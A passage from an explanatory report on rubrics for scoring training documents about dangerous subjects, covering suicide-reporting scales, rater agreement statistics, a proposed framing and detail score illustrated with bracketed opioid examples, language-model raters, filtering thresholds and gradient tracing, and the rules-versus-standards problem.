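The team discussed the draft definitions, and four raters then tried them independently on five articles. The team rewrote the definitions that the raters' disagreements showed to be vague, sent the scale to five outside experts on suicide contagion, revised it again and tested it on ten more articles. The team then rated the full set of 220 American news articles, published around the time of the deaths of the fashion designer Kate Spade and the chef Anthony Bourdain in June 2018. Sorensen and one of five other raters independently rated each article.

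The Illinois Department of Public Health's *media guidelines* recommend the finished scale to journalists as a check that takes less than five minutes.

### Where raters agree

The two sets of ratings matched 81 percent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.62. The average conceals large differences between criteria:

| Criterion | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide note | 97% | 0.98 |
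| Method and scene | 92% | 0.94 |
| Pictures | 92% | 0.83 |
| Sources of help | 81% | 0.74 |
| Non-stigmatizing language | 83% | 0.59 |
| Reasons and risk factors | 77% | 0.57 |
| Framing of suicide | 74% | 0.51 |
| Factual information | 68% | 0.45 |
| Sensational language | 73% | 0.38 |
| Glamorization | 76% | 0.17 |

Raters agreed most on whether an article included something and least on how the article treated it, but a rubric needs criteria of the second kind to score framing. Agreement is also low for other evaluative judgments. For example, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites kappas of only 0.21 to 0.36 for how strongly a news tweet works as clickbait.

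The kappa of 0.94 for method is slightly too high, because 92 percent agreement on three levels, with the linear weighting that Sorensen and colleagues used, can't produce a kappa much above 0.92. They probably left out or recoded articles that one of the two raters had marked "not applicable". Agreement on method is very high either way, but anyone who adds a "not applicable" option should say how they counted it.

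The kappa of 0.17 for glamorization looks disastrous beside a raw agreement of 76 percent. Part of the explanation is that few of the articles glamorized suicide, which lowers kappa through its correction for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If nearly every article is free of glamour, two raters who hardly read them will still agree most of the time by marking nearly everything as fine. The agreement expected by chance is therefore high, which leaves little room for improvement, and each disagreement costs more. In this invented example, two raters check 100 articles for a feature that is common in one set and rare in the other:

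| | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag the article | 38 | 6 |
| Only one flags it | 24 | 24 |
| Neither flags it | 38 | 70 |
| Raw agreement | 76% | 76% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 70.5% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.19 |

The raters disagree about 24 articles in both sets, yet kappa falls by almost two-thirds. (The example is simpler than TEMPOS, whose kappas give partial credit when raters differ by one level.)

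Some statisticians therefore recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three people classify 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomized individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 84 percent, but kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. They conclude that using AC1 might always be appropriate. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) also used AC1, for a reporting checklist with a "not applicable" option, because ratings on such checklists are often lopsided.

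AC1 can overstate agreement when a rubric has to find rare texts. The three people in the clinical-trial study agreed about the ordinary trials but disagreed about the unusual ones. One counted four community trials, another counted six, and the third counted none. In the invented example, the AC1 for the rare feature would be 0.66, although the raters agreed on only 6 of the 30 articles that at least one of them had flagged. Reporting that count alongside either measure is more informative. *Measuring agreement among several raters* likewise advises calculating agreement separately for each category.

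The definition of glamorization is also harder to apply than the one for notes. An article scores 1 if it idealises the dead person's life without acknowledging their struggles, so the rater has to judge how the article portrays the person as well as how it treats the death. Two careful raters could easily disagree about an ordinary, affectionate obituary.

### Fewer levels or fewer questions

Going back to present-or-absent items can improve agreement. In *Progress towards prevention of suicide in India by improving print media reporting*, two coders scored 100 pilot articles on such items, each with a definition and examples. Their kappas ranged from 0.84 to 1.

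Coders still have to decide what counts as a yes when an item is yes-or-no. *Newspaper reporting on a cluster of suicides in the UK* (John, Hawton and colleagues, 2017) used PRINTQUAL, a present-or-absent scale with 19 signs of poor reporting and four of good. Most items had a kappa of at least 0.75, but "explicit details" of the method was one of three that met only the lower standard of 0.60. PRINTQUAL coders have to decide when a mention becomes explicit, whereas TEMPOS has a middle level for brief mentions. Differences in coders and articles could also explain the gap, so this is only weak evidence that the middle level helps.

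Another solution is to drop the items that are hard to score. Vijayakumar, Shastri and colleagues (2021), in *Application of a Scorecard Tool for Assessing and Engaging Media*, scored 1,318 suicide reports in Indian newspapers on ten good practices and ten bad ones. They left out sensationalizing and glamorizing language because it was too subjective. That is reasonable for a scorecard meant to give newspapers simple feedback, and it still identified many faults. For example, 86 percent of the reports mentioned the method. But a developer who left out the same items would have no way to catch a post that makes an overdose sound stylish without saying anything about how it happened.

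A smaller problem is that many editorial rules are prohibitions, and a rater who has to answer "no" to "does not use stigmatising language" can easily get it backwards. *Examining the quality of news media reporting of complex mental illness* avoided this by rewording such rules as plain statements, such as "used stigmatising language", and reversing the scores afterwards. The researchers needed five rounds of double coding to settle the instructions. They also adapted the guidelines for text without pictures, as most developers would have to do.

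### Why operational detail needs its own score

TEMPOS gives every criterion the same weight. An article that describes in full how someone died but is otherwise perfect gets a 0 for method and a 2 for each of the other nine criteria. It scores 18 out of 20, or 90 percent, which is above the study's average of about 75 percent. An article whose only fault is that it lists no sources of help also scores 90 percent, so the total doesn't show which of the two faults an article has.

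Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that breaking some rules probably carries more risk than breaking others, and suggest that later versions might use weights. Weights alone would not be enough. The method criterion would need more weight than the other nine combined for full detail to pull an otherwise perfect article below 50 percent. The total would then mostly measure detail and barely reflect how the article treats its subject.

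Keeping the two apart avoids this. A separate score for operational detail could run from 0 to 3:

| Detail score | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about how anyone carries out the dangerous act |
| 1 | General facts, such as the name of a drug, that give little practical help |
| 2 | Specific particulars that would help, such as what a product looks like or where people get it, but with important information missing |
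| 3 | Enough for a reader to act on without looking anything up |

The rater gives the document as a whole the highest level that applies, rather than an average, because a working recipe is just as usable after twenty pages of harmless history. Reading the whole document also lets the rater combine details from different paragraphs.

Warnings and good intentions don't lower the detail score, and safety information, such as how to store a chemical, doesn't raise it.

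### Six items for framing

The framing score below is an illustration. Its items come from the editorial rules that seemed most useful for training text, but its weights are invented and untested.

| Item | Question for the rater | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Does the text avoid presenting the act as attractive, admirable or a solution? | 3 |
| Accurate consequences | Does it describe the risks without exaggerating them or playing them down? | 2 |
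| Attribution of interested claims | Can a reader tell who is making a claim that benefits them? | 2 |
| Non-stigmatizing description | Does it describe the people involved without contempt? | 1 |
| Proportion | Does it give each point the emphasis that the evidence supports? | 1 |
| Constructive context | Does it explain what prevents the harm or helps afterwards? | 1 |

As in TEMPOS, each item gets a 0, 1 or 2, and 2 is always the best rating. A text that does not endorse the act therefore gets a 2 for endorsement.

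Endorsement has the largest weight because it comes closest to measuring whether a text promotes a harm or only discusses it. Non-stigmatizing description has a small weight because it is the easiest to score unfairly. The rater should judge how a text portrays people and ignore isolated words, so an old medical paper that calls its patients "addicts" throughout can still get a 2 if it treats them with respect. To score on constructive context, a text has to explain something, such as how people recover or what to do when someone stops breathing, so a helpline number alone earns no points.

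Each item needs definitions as concrete as the ones for suicide notes. For endorsement, they might read:

| Rating | Endorsement |
|---|---|
| 2 | The writer never presents the act as attractive, admirable or a solution. If the text reports someone else's praise, it says whose praise it is and doesn't adopt it. The writer need not condemn the act. |
| 1 | The text is mainly neutral or critical, but at least one phrase or scene makes the act appealing. |
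| 0 | The writer recommends, celebrates or sells the act, or fills the text with other people's praise and leaves it unanswered. |
| Not applicable | Never available for this item |

The sentence about condemnation is there so that raters don't penalize encyclopedia articles, which are not allowed to express disapproval. The middle level is for texts such as a stern newspaper story that includes a thrilling description of the high. Raters are asked to point to a phrase, so that two who disagree have something specific to argue about.

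Attribution applies to claims by anyone who gains if readers believe them, such as a drug company, an armed group or a police force asking for money:

| Rating | Attribution of interested claims |
|---|---|
| 2 | The text attributes every such claim, makes the source's interest clear, and reports contrary evidence if reliable sources dispute the claim. |
| 1 | It attributes the claims but leaves out the source's interest or the contrary evidence. |
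| 0 | It states at least one such claim as fact. This includes claims from which the writer gains. |
| Not applicable | It contains no such claims. |

"Not applicable" needs limits. In TEMPOS, an article that never mentions a suicide note gets full marks for handling it, which is harmless for a newspaper but would inflate the score of a short web post. A two-line post that glamorises an overdose and makes no interested claims might get a 1 for description, a 1 for proportion and a 0 for everything else except attribution. Under the formula below, it would score 0.13 if attribution were marked "not applicable", but 0.30 if it automatically got a 2 for attribution.

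### Four texts on one opioid

The framing score is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 1:

framing score = sum of (weight × rating) / (2 × sum of the weights of the applicable items)

The 2 in the denominator is the best possible rating. The four texts below are invented and are all about the same opioid. Square brackets again stand for specific details.

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Harm-reduction alert | "Tablets sold as [opioid] near [place] this week are far stronger than usual. They are [colour and marking]. Two people have stopped breathing after taking them. It is safest not to take any. If you do, have someone with you who can call an ambulance, and don't drink." |
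| Encyclopedia entry | "[Opioid] is a painkiller that [company] introduced in [year]. Hospitals use it after surgery. It can cause dependence. The company, which held the patent, promoted it as less addictive than older opioids, but later reviews rejected this claim." |
| Tabloid story | "Zombie drug [opioid] has turned our town into a graveyard after two deaths. Just touching it can kill, police said. But hopeless addicts were queuing last night for the ultimate high." |
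| Seller's post | "Best [opioid] around, totally safe, and you'll never have a better night. Everyone comes back for more. [Product and price.] Message [account] and you'll have it tomorrow." |

A rater might score them like this:

| Item (weight) | Alert | Encyclopedia | Tabloid | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (3) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Accurate consequences (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution (2) | N/A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
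| Description of people (1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportion (1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Constructive context (1) | 2 | N/A | 0 | 0 |
| **Framing score** | **1.00** | **0.89** | **0.25** | **0.10** |
| **Detail score** | **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |

The encyclopedia entry loses a point because it mentions dependence but not that the drug can stop someone's breathing. The constructive context item doesn't apply, since an encyclopedia isn't meant to give advice. If the rater had given the entry a 0 on that item instead, its score would have dropped from 0.89 to 0.80 for following the encyclopedia's editorial rules.

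The tabloid story gets a 1 for endorsement because it condemns the drug but also calls it "the ultimate high". It names the police as the source of the claim about touching the drug, but leaves out that toxicologists consider poisoning by touch extremely unlikely. Its weighted ratings add up to 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 5, and the last three items add nothing. The weights total 10, so the framing score is 5/20, or 0.25.

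The seller's post gets a 1 for describing people because it shows no contempt for drug users but treats them only as customers. The 1 for proportion is generous, since the post talks only about pleasure. A stricter rater would give it a 0, which would halve the framing score to 0.05 but wouldn't change what a developer should do with the post.

The alert and the seller's post differ only in framing. Both identify a product and where people can get it, so the detail scores don't distinguish them.

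Without weights, the tabloid story and the seller's post would tie at 2 points out of 12, or 0.17. The tabloid story is bad journalism, but it attributes its claim to the police and mostly presents the drug as dangerous, while the post invites people to buy it. The weights separate the two by counting endorsement and attribution more heavily.

However, that result depends on the choice of weights. If endorsement had a weight of 1 and non-stigmatizing description a weight of 3, the seller's post would score 0.20 and the tabloid story 0.15. A developer should therefore try several plausible sets of weights on texts that people have already ranked, and distrust any decision that changes with a small adjustment. Asking specialists to choose the weights would help, but they would still be guessing about the effect on a model. John and colleagues had a weighted version of PRINTQUAL but chose to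 report simple counts.

Weights reduce the flaw in TEMPOS but don't remove it. A polished essay that recommends the drug would get a 0 for endorsement, but if it earned a 2 on everything else, it would still score 14/20, or 0.70. One remedy is to treat any text with a 0 for endorsement as poorly framed, whatever its total. The other items would then affect the rating only of texts that don't promote the act.

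### What to do with the two scores

No published experiment tests how a developer should treat each combination of framing and detail, so the following table is a proposal based on the experiments with filtering, tags and comments. In the table, a framing score of 0.70 or more counts as good, and a score below 0.40 or a 0 for endorsement counts as poor. The 0.70 and 0.40 cut-offs are also invented.

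| | Detail 0 or 1 | Detail 2 | Detail 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good framing** | Keep | Keep, but don't repeat it in training | Cut the detailed passage and keep the rest |
| **Mixed framing** | Keep at a lower weight | Cut the particulars and keep the rest at a lower weight | Cut the passage, or remove the document if little is left |
| **Poor framing** | Keep at a low weight, with a tag or comment | Remove | Remove |

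The encyclopedia entry stays as it is, and only one copy of the alert stays. A developer who can edit documents could cut the alert's description of the tablets' colour and marking, which will soon be out of date, and keep the general advice.

The tabloid story is poorly framed but contains almost no practical information, so it can stay at a low weight, with a comment that corrects the claim about touching the drug. The seller's post contains little besides practical details and a sales pitch, so it is removed.

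Good intentions matter least in the top right cell. As far as the experiment with flawed code can show, a well-written warning that contains complete instructions still teaches them, so the developer should cut the instructions. If they run through the whole document, as in a technical manual, there may be nothing worth keeping.

The columns can't mean the same for every subject. Detail that is "enough to act on" is trivial when the subject is drinking alcohol and very serious when it is a weapon that could kill thousands. For such weapons, a developer might remove a document at detail 2 even with perfect framing, because someone could find the missing part elsewhere. For medicines, cutting every passage at detail 3 would remove much of what nurses and pharmacists need a model to know, so a developer might exempt clinical references. Before scoring begins, the developer should decide for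 each subject how bad the worst outcome would be and who needs the information, so that the rater only has to report what is in the text.

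## Applying the rubric with a language model and checking the scores

A rubric is useful for scoring a corpus only if the rater model applies it accurately. Researchers have tested how well models apply one set of editorial rules, WHO's advice on reporting suicide.

### Rater models and the WHO rules

In *Applying language models for suicide prevention*, Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues (2025) gave 40 Hebrew newspaper articles to ChatGPT-4 and Claude Opus, and two psychology students scored the same articles independently. All four answered 13 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the headline mentions suicide and whether the article gives a single reason for it. The team left out two other questions, on pictures and front-page placement. They prompted each model to act as a professor and newspaper editor and to answer the questions one at a time.

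They compared the totals using the intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures how closely numerical ratings match. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

| Raters | ICC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| The two students | 0.92 (0.85–0.96) |
| ChatGPT-4 and each student | 0.81 (0.64–0.90) and 0.87 (0.75–0.93) |
| Claude Opus and each student | 0.73 (0.46–0.86) and 0.78 (0.49–0.90) |
| The two models | 0.68 (0.27–0.85) |

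The models agreed less with each other than with the students, so a developer who changes the rater model should expect different scores. Claude gave an average total of 6.4, compared with about 7.2 for the students and 7.5 for ChatGPT-4. Claude seems to have been more lenient, because the prompt words every question so that a yes counts as a fault, and a lower total therefore means fewer faults. It is nevertheless described in the abstract as tending to estimate lower compliance. The team wrote the prompt for ChatGPT-4 and thinks one written for Claude might have worked better.

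*The role of generative artificial intelligence in evaluating adherence to responsible press* (Elyospeh, Nobile and colleagues, 2025; the same first author, whose name the journal spells differently) describes a larger test on 120 articles, 40 each in English, Hebrew and French. The ICC with the average human score was 0.79 for GPT-4o, 0.72 for Claude 3 Opus, and 0.81 for the average of the two models' scores.

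These figures slightly overstate the agreement. They appear to be "average-measure" ICCs, which estimate how reliable two sets of scores would be if averaged together, and are therefore higher than the agreement between the two sets. The standard deviations in the paper imply an ordinary correlation of about 0.69 between the models' combined scores and the human scores. The average totals were almost identical, at 7.12 and 7.00, but the difference on a single article had a standard deviation of 1.19, so gaps of a point or more were common. Agreement was lowest in English, possibly because the human raters of the English articles were not native speakers.

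Both studies used models that were current in 2024, so today's models may do better. *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage*, a follow-up by Levi-Belz and Elyoseph (2026), doesn't name its models in the published abstract. Their system scored 120 articles with an ICC of 0.77 against human raters and then rewrote them. Average compliance rose from about 45 to about 85 percent, and a new group of human raters confirmed the improvement, which is more convincing than the system's own scores would be. But compliance doesn't show that a rewritten article stayed accurate, so a developer who rewrites training documents would also have to check the facts.

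### What a total can hide

None of the three publications reports agreement on each question across all its articles. Elyoseph and colleagues give a kappa for each of four groups of questions in their methods, but in their results they report only whether the raters' average scores differed. Even so, the models seem to have trouble judging framing. ChatGPT-4's totals didn't differ significantly from the students', but it found significantly more faults than they did in how articles explained a suicide, such as giving one cause, while Claude found significantly fewer. The four raters didn't differ significantly on whether an article included information about prevention.

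The three-language paper prints the answers for one Hebrew article, chosen to illustrate disagreement. Both models marked the headline as mentioning suicide, but neither human rater did. Claude also missed the single-cause explanation that the other three raters had found. If a rater wrongly flags a headline and misses a single-cause explanation, the two errors cancel out in the total score.

An ICC can be high even when raters make much worse errors than that. Suppose each of 13 questions gets a yes for half the articles, and the answer to one question doesn't predict the answer to another. Two raters agree perfectly on ten factual questions but only as often as chance on three questions about framing. Their totals share 10/13 of their variation, so the expected correlation is 0.77. The ICC in the 2026 follow-up was also 0.77. Nothing suggests that its raters were guessing about framing,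 but the ICC alone can't rule that out.

A developer should report agreement for each rubric item and compare the model with people on the same item. The raters who tested TEMPOS agreed with each other far more on suicide notes than on glamorization, so a model that matches people on glamorization may only be reproducing their inconsistent judgments.

### How well models recognise frames

For framing itself, the most useful test is *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025), though it studied a different subject, American news coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of the researchers read a sample of articles, defined seven frames, and marked which frames appeared in each of 100 articles. They discussed their disagreements and marked the articles again. The team then gave the same task to several language models. It also tested them on a simpler task, deciding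 whether each of 500 articles was mainly about mpox.

| Task (kappa) | People, first round | People, second round | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the article about mpox? | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| All seven frames, on average | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Racial disparities and the name "monkeypox" | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Human-interest stories | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
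| Sexual stigma and transmission | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Epidemic preparedness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Every model identified the subject much more reliably than the frames. A simple program that counts words and ignores their order reached a kappa of 0.90 on subject but only 0.28 on frames. DeBERTa, a small model of the kind developers often train as classifiers, scored 0.95 on subject and 0.45 on frames. It learned from only a few hundred labelled articles, so more data might narrow the gap, but a developer should expect a small classifier to lose more accuracy on framing than on subject.

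In the first round of Kunjar and colleagues' study, Claude did slightly better than the two human coders. This is the fairer comparison for a model that had only the written definitions. The study concludes that people outperformed every model, which is true of the second round, but by then the coders had discussed their disagreements, and one coder's final labels served as the correct answers. The discussion seems to have helped most. The team tried to imitate it by giving a model human feedback, but that was less successful.

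The open models tended to report frames that weren't there. A rater model that makes the same mistake about glamour will mark down sober articles. But these frames describe what a story stresses, and none is quite the same as endorsing a dangerous act, so the kappas are only a rough guide to how accurately a model would score the endorsement item.

### From a sample to a whole corpus

Once the rater model agrees well enough with people, it can label the sample that trains the small classifier. That sample needs more harmful pages than a random draw would contain. Maini and colleagues combined 30,000 random web pages with 9,000 toxic examples from 4chan and two existing datasets. They also weighted errors on unsafe examples more heavily during training, by a factor of 100 for their larger classifiers. Both steps help a classifier catch harmful text but make it more likely to flag harmless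 text.

For a framing score, the sample also needs many responsible pages on dangerous subjects, such as prevention leaflets and drug alerts. If nearly every page about overdoses in the sample glamorises them, the classifier can perform well just by detecting that a page is about overdoses.

To test the classifier, the developer needs pages that it wasn't trained on. Maini and colleagues tested theirs against labels from GPT-4o-mini, but human labels are a better test.

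Long pages cause a further problem because small classifiers process them in pieces. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless pieces and the developer keeps the highest score of any piece, a harmless page of 20 pieces has an 18 percent chance of being flagged (1 − 0.99²⁰, if the errors are independent). Books and long reports are the most likely to be wrongly flagged. Keeping the highest score still makes sense for operational detail. For framing, the developer could attach the title and opening paragraph to every piece and average the scores, or send long pages to a model that can process them whole.

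### How many good pages a threshold removes

The last step is to choose a threshold, the score at which the developer acts. A low false-positive rate, meaning the share of good pages that the filter flags, can look reassuring when harmful pages are rare. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Kind of page | Pages | Share flagged | Pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
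| Responsible, on a dangerous subject | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 |
| Everything else | 979,000 | 1% | 9,790 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **2.1%** | **20,690** |

The filter catches 90 percent of harmful pages and wrongly flags only 2 percent of good ones. But there are 999 good pages for every harmful one, so 19,790 of the 20,690 flagged pages are good. That is 22 good pages lost for each harmful page removed. The general formula for the share of flagged pages that are harmful is:

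precision = (*p* × *r*) / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of pages that are harmful, *r* is the share of harmful pages the filter catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate. With *p* = 0.001, *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.0198, precision is about 4 percent.

The average also doesn't show where the errors are concentrated. A developer might never notice that the corpus has lost about 2 percent of its pages, but those pages include half of its responsible writing on dangerous subjects.

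A second check can greatly improve precision. The flagged pages are a small part of the corpus, so the developer can have a larger model read them. If that model confirms the flags on 95 percent of the harmful pages and 5 percent of the good ones, the developer removes 855 harmful pages and about 990 good ones. Precision rises from 4 to 46 percent, but the developer misses 45 more harmful pages. The second model should be different from the one that labelled the training sample, because the classifier learned that model's mistakes and the same model would tend to confirm them.

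Raising the threshold also keeps more good pages but lets more harmful ones through, so a developer could require a higher score to remove a page than to tag it or lower its weight.

To estimate these rates for a real corpus, people have to read pages from both sides of the threshold. A few hundred flagged pages give a fair estimate of precision. Missed harmful pages are much harder to count. In the example, they make up about one in 10,000 unflagged pages, so someone who read 1,000 would probably find none. A more practical method is to sample extra pages from just below the threshold and from sites known for harmful material, then adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling.

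### Failures and how to find them

Small rater models can flag text that hardly anyone would think dangerous. In the tests by Maini and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave 4 out of 5 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The article opened with a joke about the sun. A smaller Llama model gave a 3 to rainfall forecasts for a Canadian valley, for "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity", and a small Qwen model gave a 3 to Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, for "illegal activity".

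The formatting may have made this worse. The Llama models got the output format wrong about a quarter of the time, so the team started each answer for them, which left no room for reasoning before the score. Errors like these are easy to find if the rater has to give a reason. A developer can search for reasons unrelated to the text, or ask the rater to quote the words it objects to and reject any quotation that doesn't appear in the text. Running the rater on a few hundred plainly harmless pages is also a quick way to measure over-scoring.

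Boilerplate can change scores in the opposite direction. A standard disclaimer removes one reason for a 2 under the 0–5 safety rubric, and a stock paragraph about prevention removes a fault under the WHO-based questions. Neither group of researchers tested how much such additions change the scores a model gives.

A rater can mistakenly attribute the words of a quoted speaker or fictional character to the writer. Mendu and colleagues found this error with news reports of hateful statements, and it probably affects novels too, especially when they are split into excerpts. Twenty lines of a drug dealer's sales talk from the middle of a crime novel may contain nothing to show that they are fiction. These errors won't show up in an overall accuracy figure, so the developer should calculate error rates separately for news, fiction, history and advice.

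Filters can also penalise the way a community writes. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) gives the clearest figures. It examined the pages removed by *C4*'s word list, estimating each page's dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets. The list had removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. A dialect model trained on tweets will make mistakes on web pages, and the figures don't show how many of the removed pages were harmless. Still, it is hard to attribute a nearly sevenfold difference to the model's mistakes or to differences in harmful content. Pages in African American English made up 0.07 percent of the filtered corpus, so even a severe bias against them would barely affect an overall error rate.

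A rater model reads context and may do better than a word list, but a developer has to measure that. One way is to change a single feature of a text and score it again. These tests are suggestions for the framing and detail scores:

| Change to the text | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Add a standard helpline notice | Neither score changes |
| Remove a warning but leave the instructions | The detail score stays the same |
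| Replace the instructions with a general description | The detail score falls, and the endorsement rating stays the same |
| Turn the writer's praise of a drug into a quotation that the writer disputes | The endorsement rating improves |
| Rewrite the text in another dialect with the same meaning | Neither score changes |

People should check the altered texts first, particularly the dialect versions, because a clumsy rewrite can change the meaning.

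### Whether the scores predict what a model learns

A rater can agree with people on every item and still give scores that are useless for training. A stronger check is whether a document's score predicts how training on the document changes a model. In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues compared the 0–5 safety rubric with a method for detecting this effect directly.

A training example's gradient describes the small changes the example would make to a model's internal numbers. Examples with similar gradients change the model in similar ways, even if they look nothing alike. The team calculated compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples in the fine-tuning dataset Tulu 3 and for 43,469 unsafe chatbot answers from another dataset. They removed the 20 percent of Tulu 3 examples whose gradients were most like those of the unsafe answers and trained models on the rest. The gradient calculation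 took only about an hour on eight data-centre chips because it used just the last four layers of a small model.

This gradient tracing worked better than the rubric, which had barely reduced the success rate of attacks on a Qwen model. Tracing cut that rate by more than a fifth, to 37.0 percent. For a small Llama model, the team also varied how much they removed:

| Share of data removed | Attack success, rubric | Attack success, tracing |
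|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Up to 10 percent, the two methods did about equally well, given that each figure has a standard error of one or two points. Beyond that, filtering with the rubric made the results worse. Reddy and colleagues suggest that it had run out of harmful examples and begun to remove ones that supported safety. Random tie-breaking among documents with the same score may also explain the decline, since removing 20 percent at random gave 40.0 percent, almost the same as the rubric. Either way, the rubric seems to have found some of the right examples but been no help in choosing among the rest. Developers should stop removing text when the scores no longer distinguish documents, and should always compare the results with random removal.

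Tracing can't replace a rubric yet. It disproportionately removed examples that no editor would object to, such as failed attempts to run Python code and simple arithmetic stories, though the team says these patterns are only suggestive. The results can also depend on which model calculates the gradients. In a separate test, the gradients of insecure code matched those of harmful answers well in one model but poorly in another. The main experiment used fine-tuning data, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and one set of unsafe answers. It measured resistance to attacks but didn't measure what a model knows about weapons or how it speaks to someone in distress.

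The same approach could test a framing score. A developer would collect pairs of documents on the same subject with the same detail score, one well framed and one poorly framed. The developer would also collect bad answers, such as replies that make an overdose sound appealing. If the framing score measures something that matters in training, the gradients of the poorly framed documents should be closer to those of the bad answers. Because similar gradients are only indirect evidence, the developer should then train small models on the well-framed documents, the poorly framed ones and a random mixture, and compare their answers. If the three models answer alike, the framing score has no demonstrated value for choosing training text, even if the rater's scores closely match people's.

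## Where editorial judgment resists codification

Some phrases in a rubric will leave the decision to whoever applies them, however carefully the developer tests it. Lawyers have long faced the same problem, and they distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers decide in advance what counts as too fast. Under a standard, such as a ban on careless driving, a court decides afterwards whether a particular driver took enough care.

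Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more effort to write, while standards take more effort to apply, because everyone who uses a standard has to work out what it requires. People are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out whether it allows what they are planning. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate matter. A manual of thousands of words can still consist of standards, and a rule can be as short as "never quote a suicide note."

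Even a rule leaves some cases open. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of debatable cases" (passage reproduced on Harvard's *legal theory* page). He called this property of language open texture, an idea that Bix (1991) traces to the philosophers Friedrich Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in a 1958 debate, went further and insisted that the words of a rule can never settle a case by themselves.

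The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* (2002) describes a 1951 British case about a man who put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it down a road. The law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they didn't think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, since one purpose of the law was to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage. Both courts knew what "vehicle" means, but they differed over how much weight to give the law's purpose.

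Editorial instructions range from near-rules to pure standards:

| Instruction | Type | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Never quote the suicide note | Almost a pure rule | Whether a close paraphrase counts |
| Do not describe the method | A rule with a wide penumbra | Whether naming a substance or a place describes the method |
| Avoid excessive detail | Mostly a standard | How much is too much |
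| Unless editorially justified | A standard | What counts as a justification, and who decides |

A step-by-step account is a clear case of what "do not describe the method" forbids. The physical detail that the Lancaster Guardian reported because a coroner had relied on it is a borderline case. The phrase "unless editorially justified" has hardly any clear cases, and it makes any rule it is attached to less certain. Ofcom's ban on "essential details" of criminal techniques, for example, is fairly exact until a broadcaster claims that exception.

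### Reasons outside the text

An editor's reason for breaking a rule may not appear anywhere in the text. In 1995, The Washington Post published a 35,000-word manifesto against industrial society by the Unabomber, a serial bomber who was still at large. Over 17 years, his bombs had killed three people and injured more than 20. He had sent the manifesto to the Post and The New York Times that June, and promised to stop killing if one of them printed it in full within 90 days.

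Both papers ran excerpts on 2 August. The final decision then passed from the editors to the two publishers, according to The Independent's *I'm a serial bomber, published, you know*. In September they met the attorney general and the FBI director, who urged them to publish. On 19 September the Post printed the whole essay, unaltered, as an eight-page supplement, and the two papers shared the cost.

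Publishing the Unabomber's manifesto was a serious breach of the usual rules for covering terrorism. The newspapers, under threat, gave a killer the platform he had demanded and printed his own words. A protocol like the one for the Christchurch trial would have kept the manifesto out. The publishers cited "public safety reasons", and the Post's executive editor said it wasn't a journalistic decision at all, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FBI said it counseled papers on publishing Unabomber’s manifesto* (1995).

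The New York Times's publisher, Arthur Sulzberger, made a blunter argument, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Papers Publish Unabomber's Manuscript*. If the bomber kept his promise, the papers would have saved lives, and if he didn't, they would have lost only the cost of the newsprint. His argument leaves out the main objection, that other people might make the same demand. Rem Rieder, who edited a journalism review, called publication "a very dangerous precedent" (Poynter, 2015).

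Publication helped to stop the bomber, though not because he kept his promise. The FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) explains that thousands of people suggested suspects after the essay appeared. One of them, David Kaczynski, described his brother Ted and handed over some of Ted's writing. The FBI compared that writing with the essay, used the results to get a search warrant, and arrested Ted Kaczynski in April 1996. The earlier excerpts and more than 20,000 tips from the public had not produced a good suspect, so printing the full text may have mattered. The arrest doesn't answer Rieder's objection, but an editor who applied the rule without exception would have denied the FBI its best lead.

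A rater model given only the essay has no information about the deadline, the FBI's advice or the chance that a reader might recognise the style. It can score only the text, which calls for the destruction of the industrial system but gives little or no operational detail.

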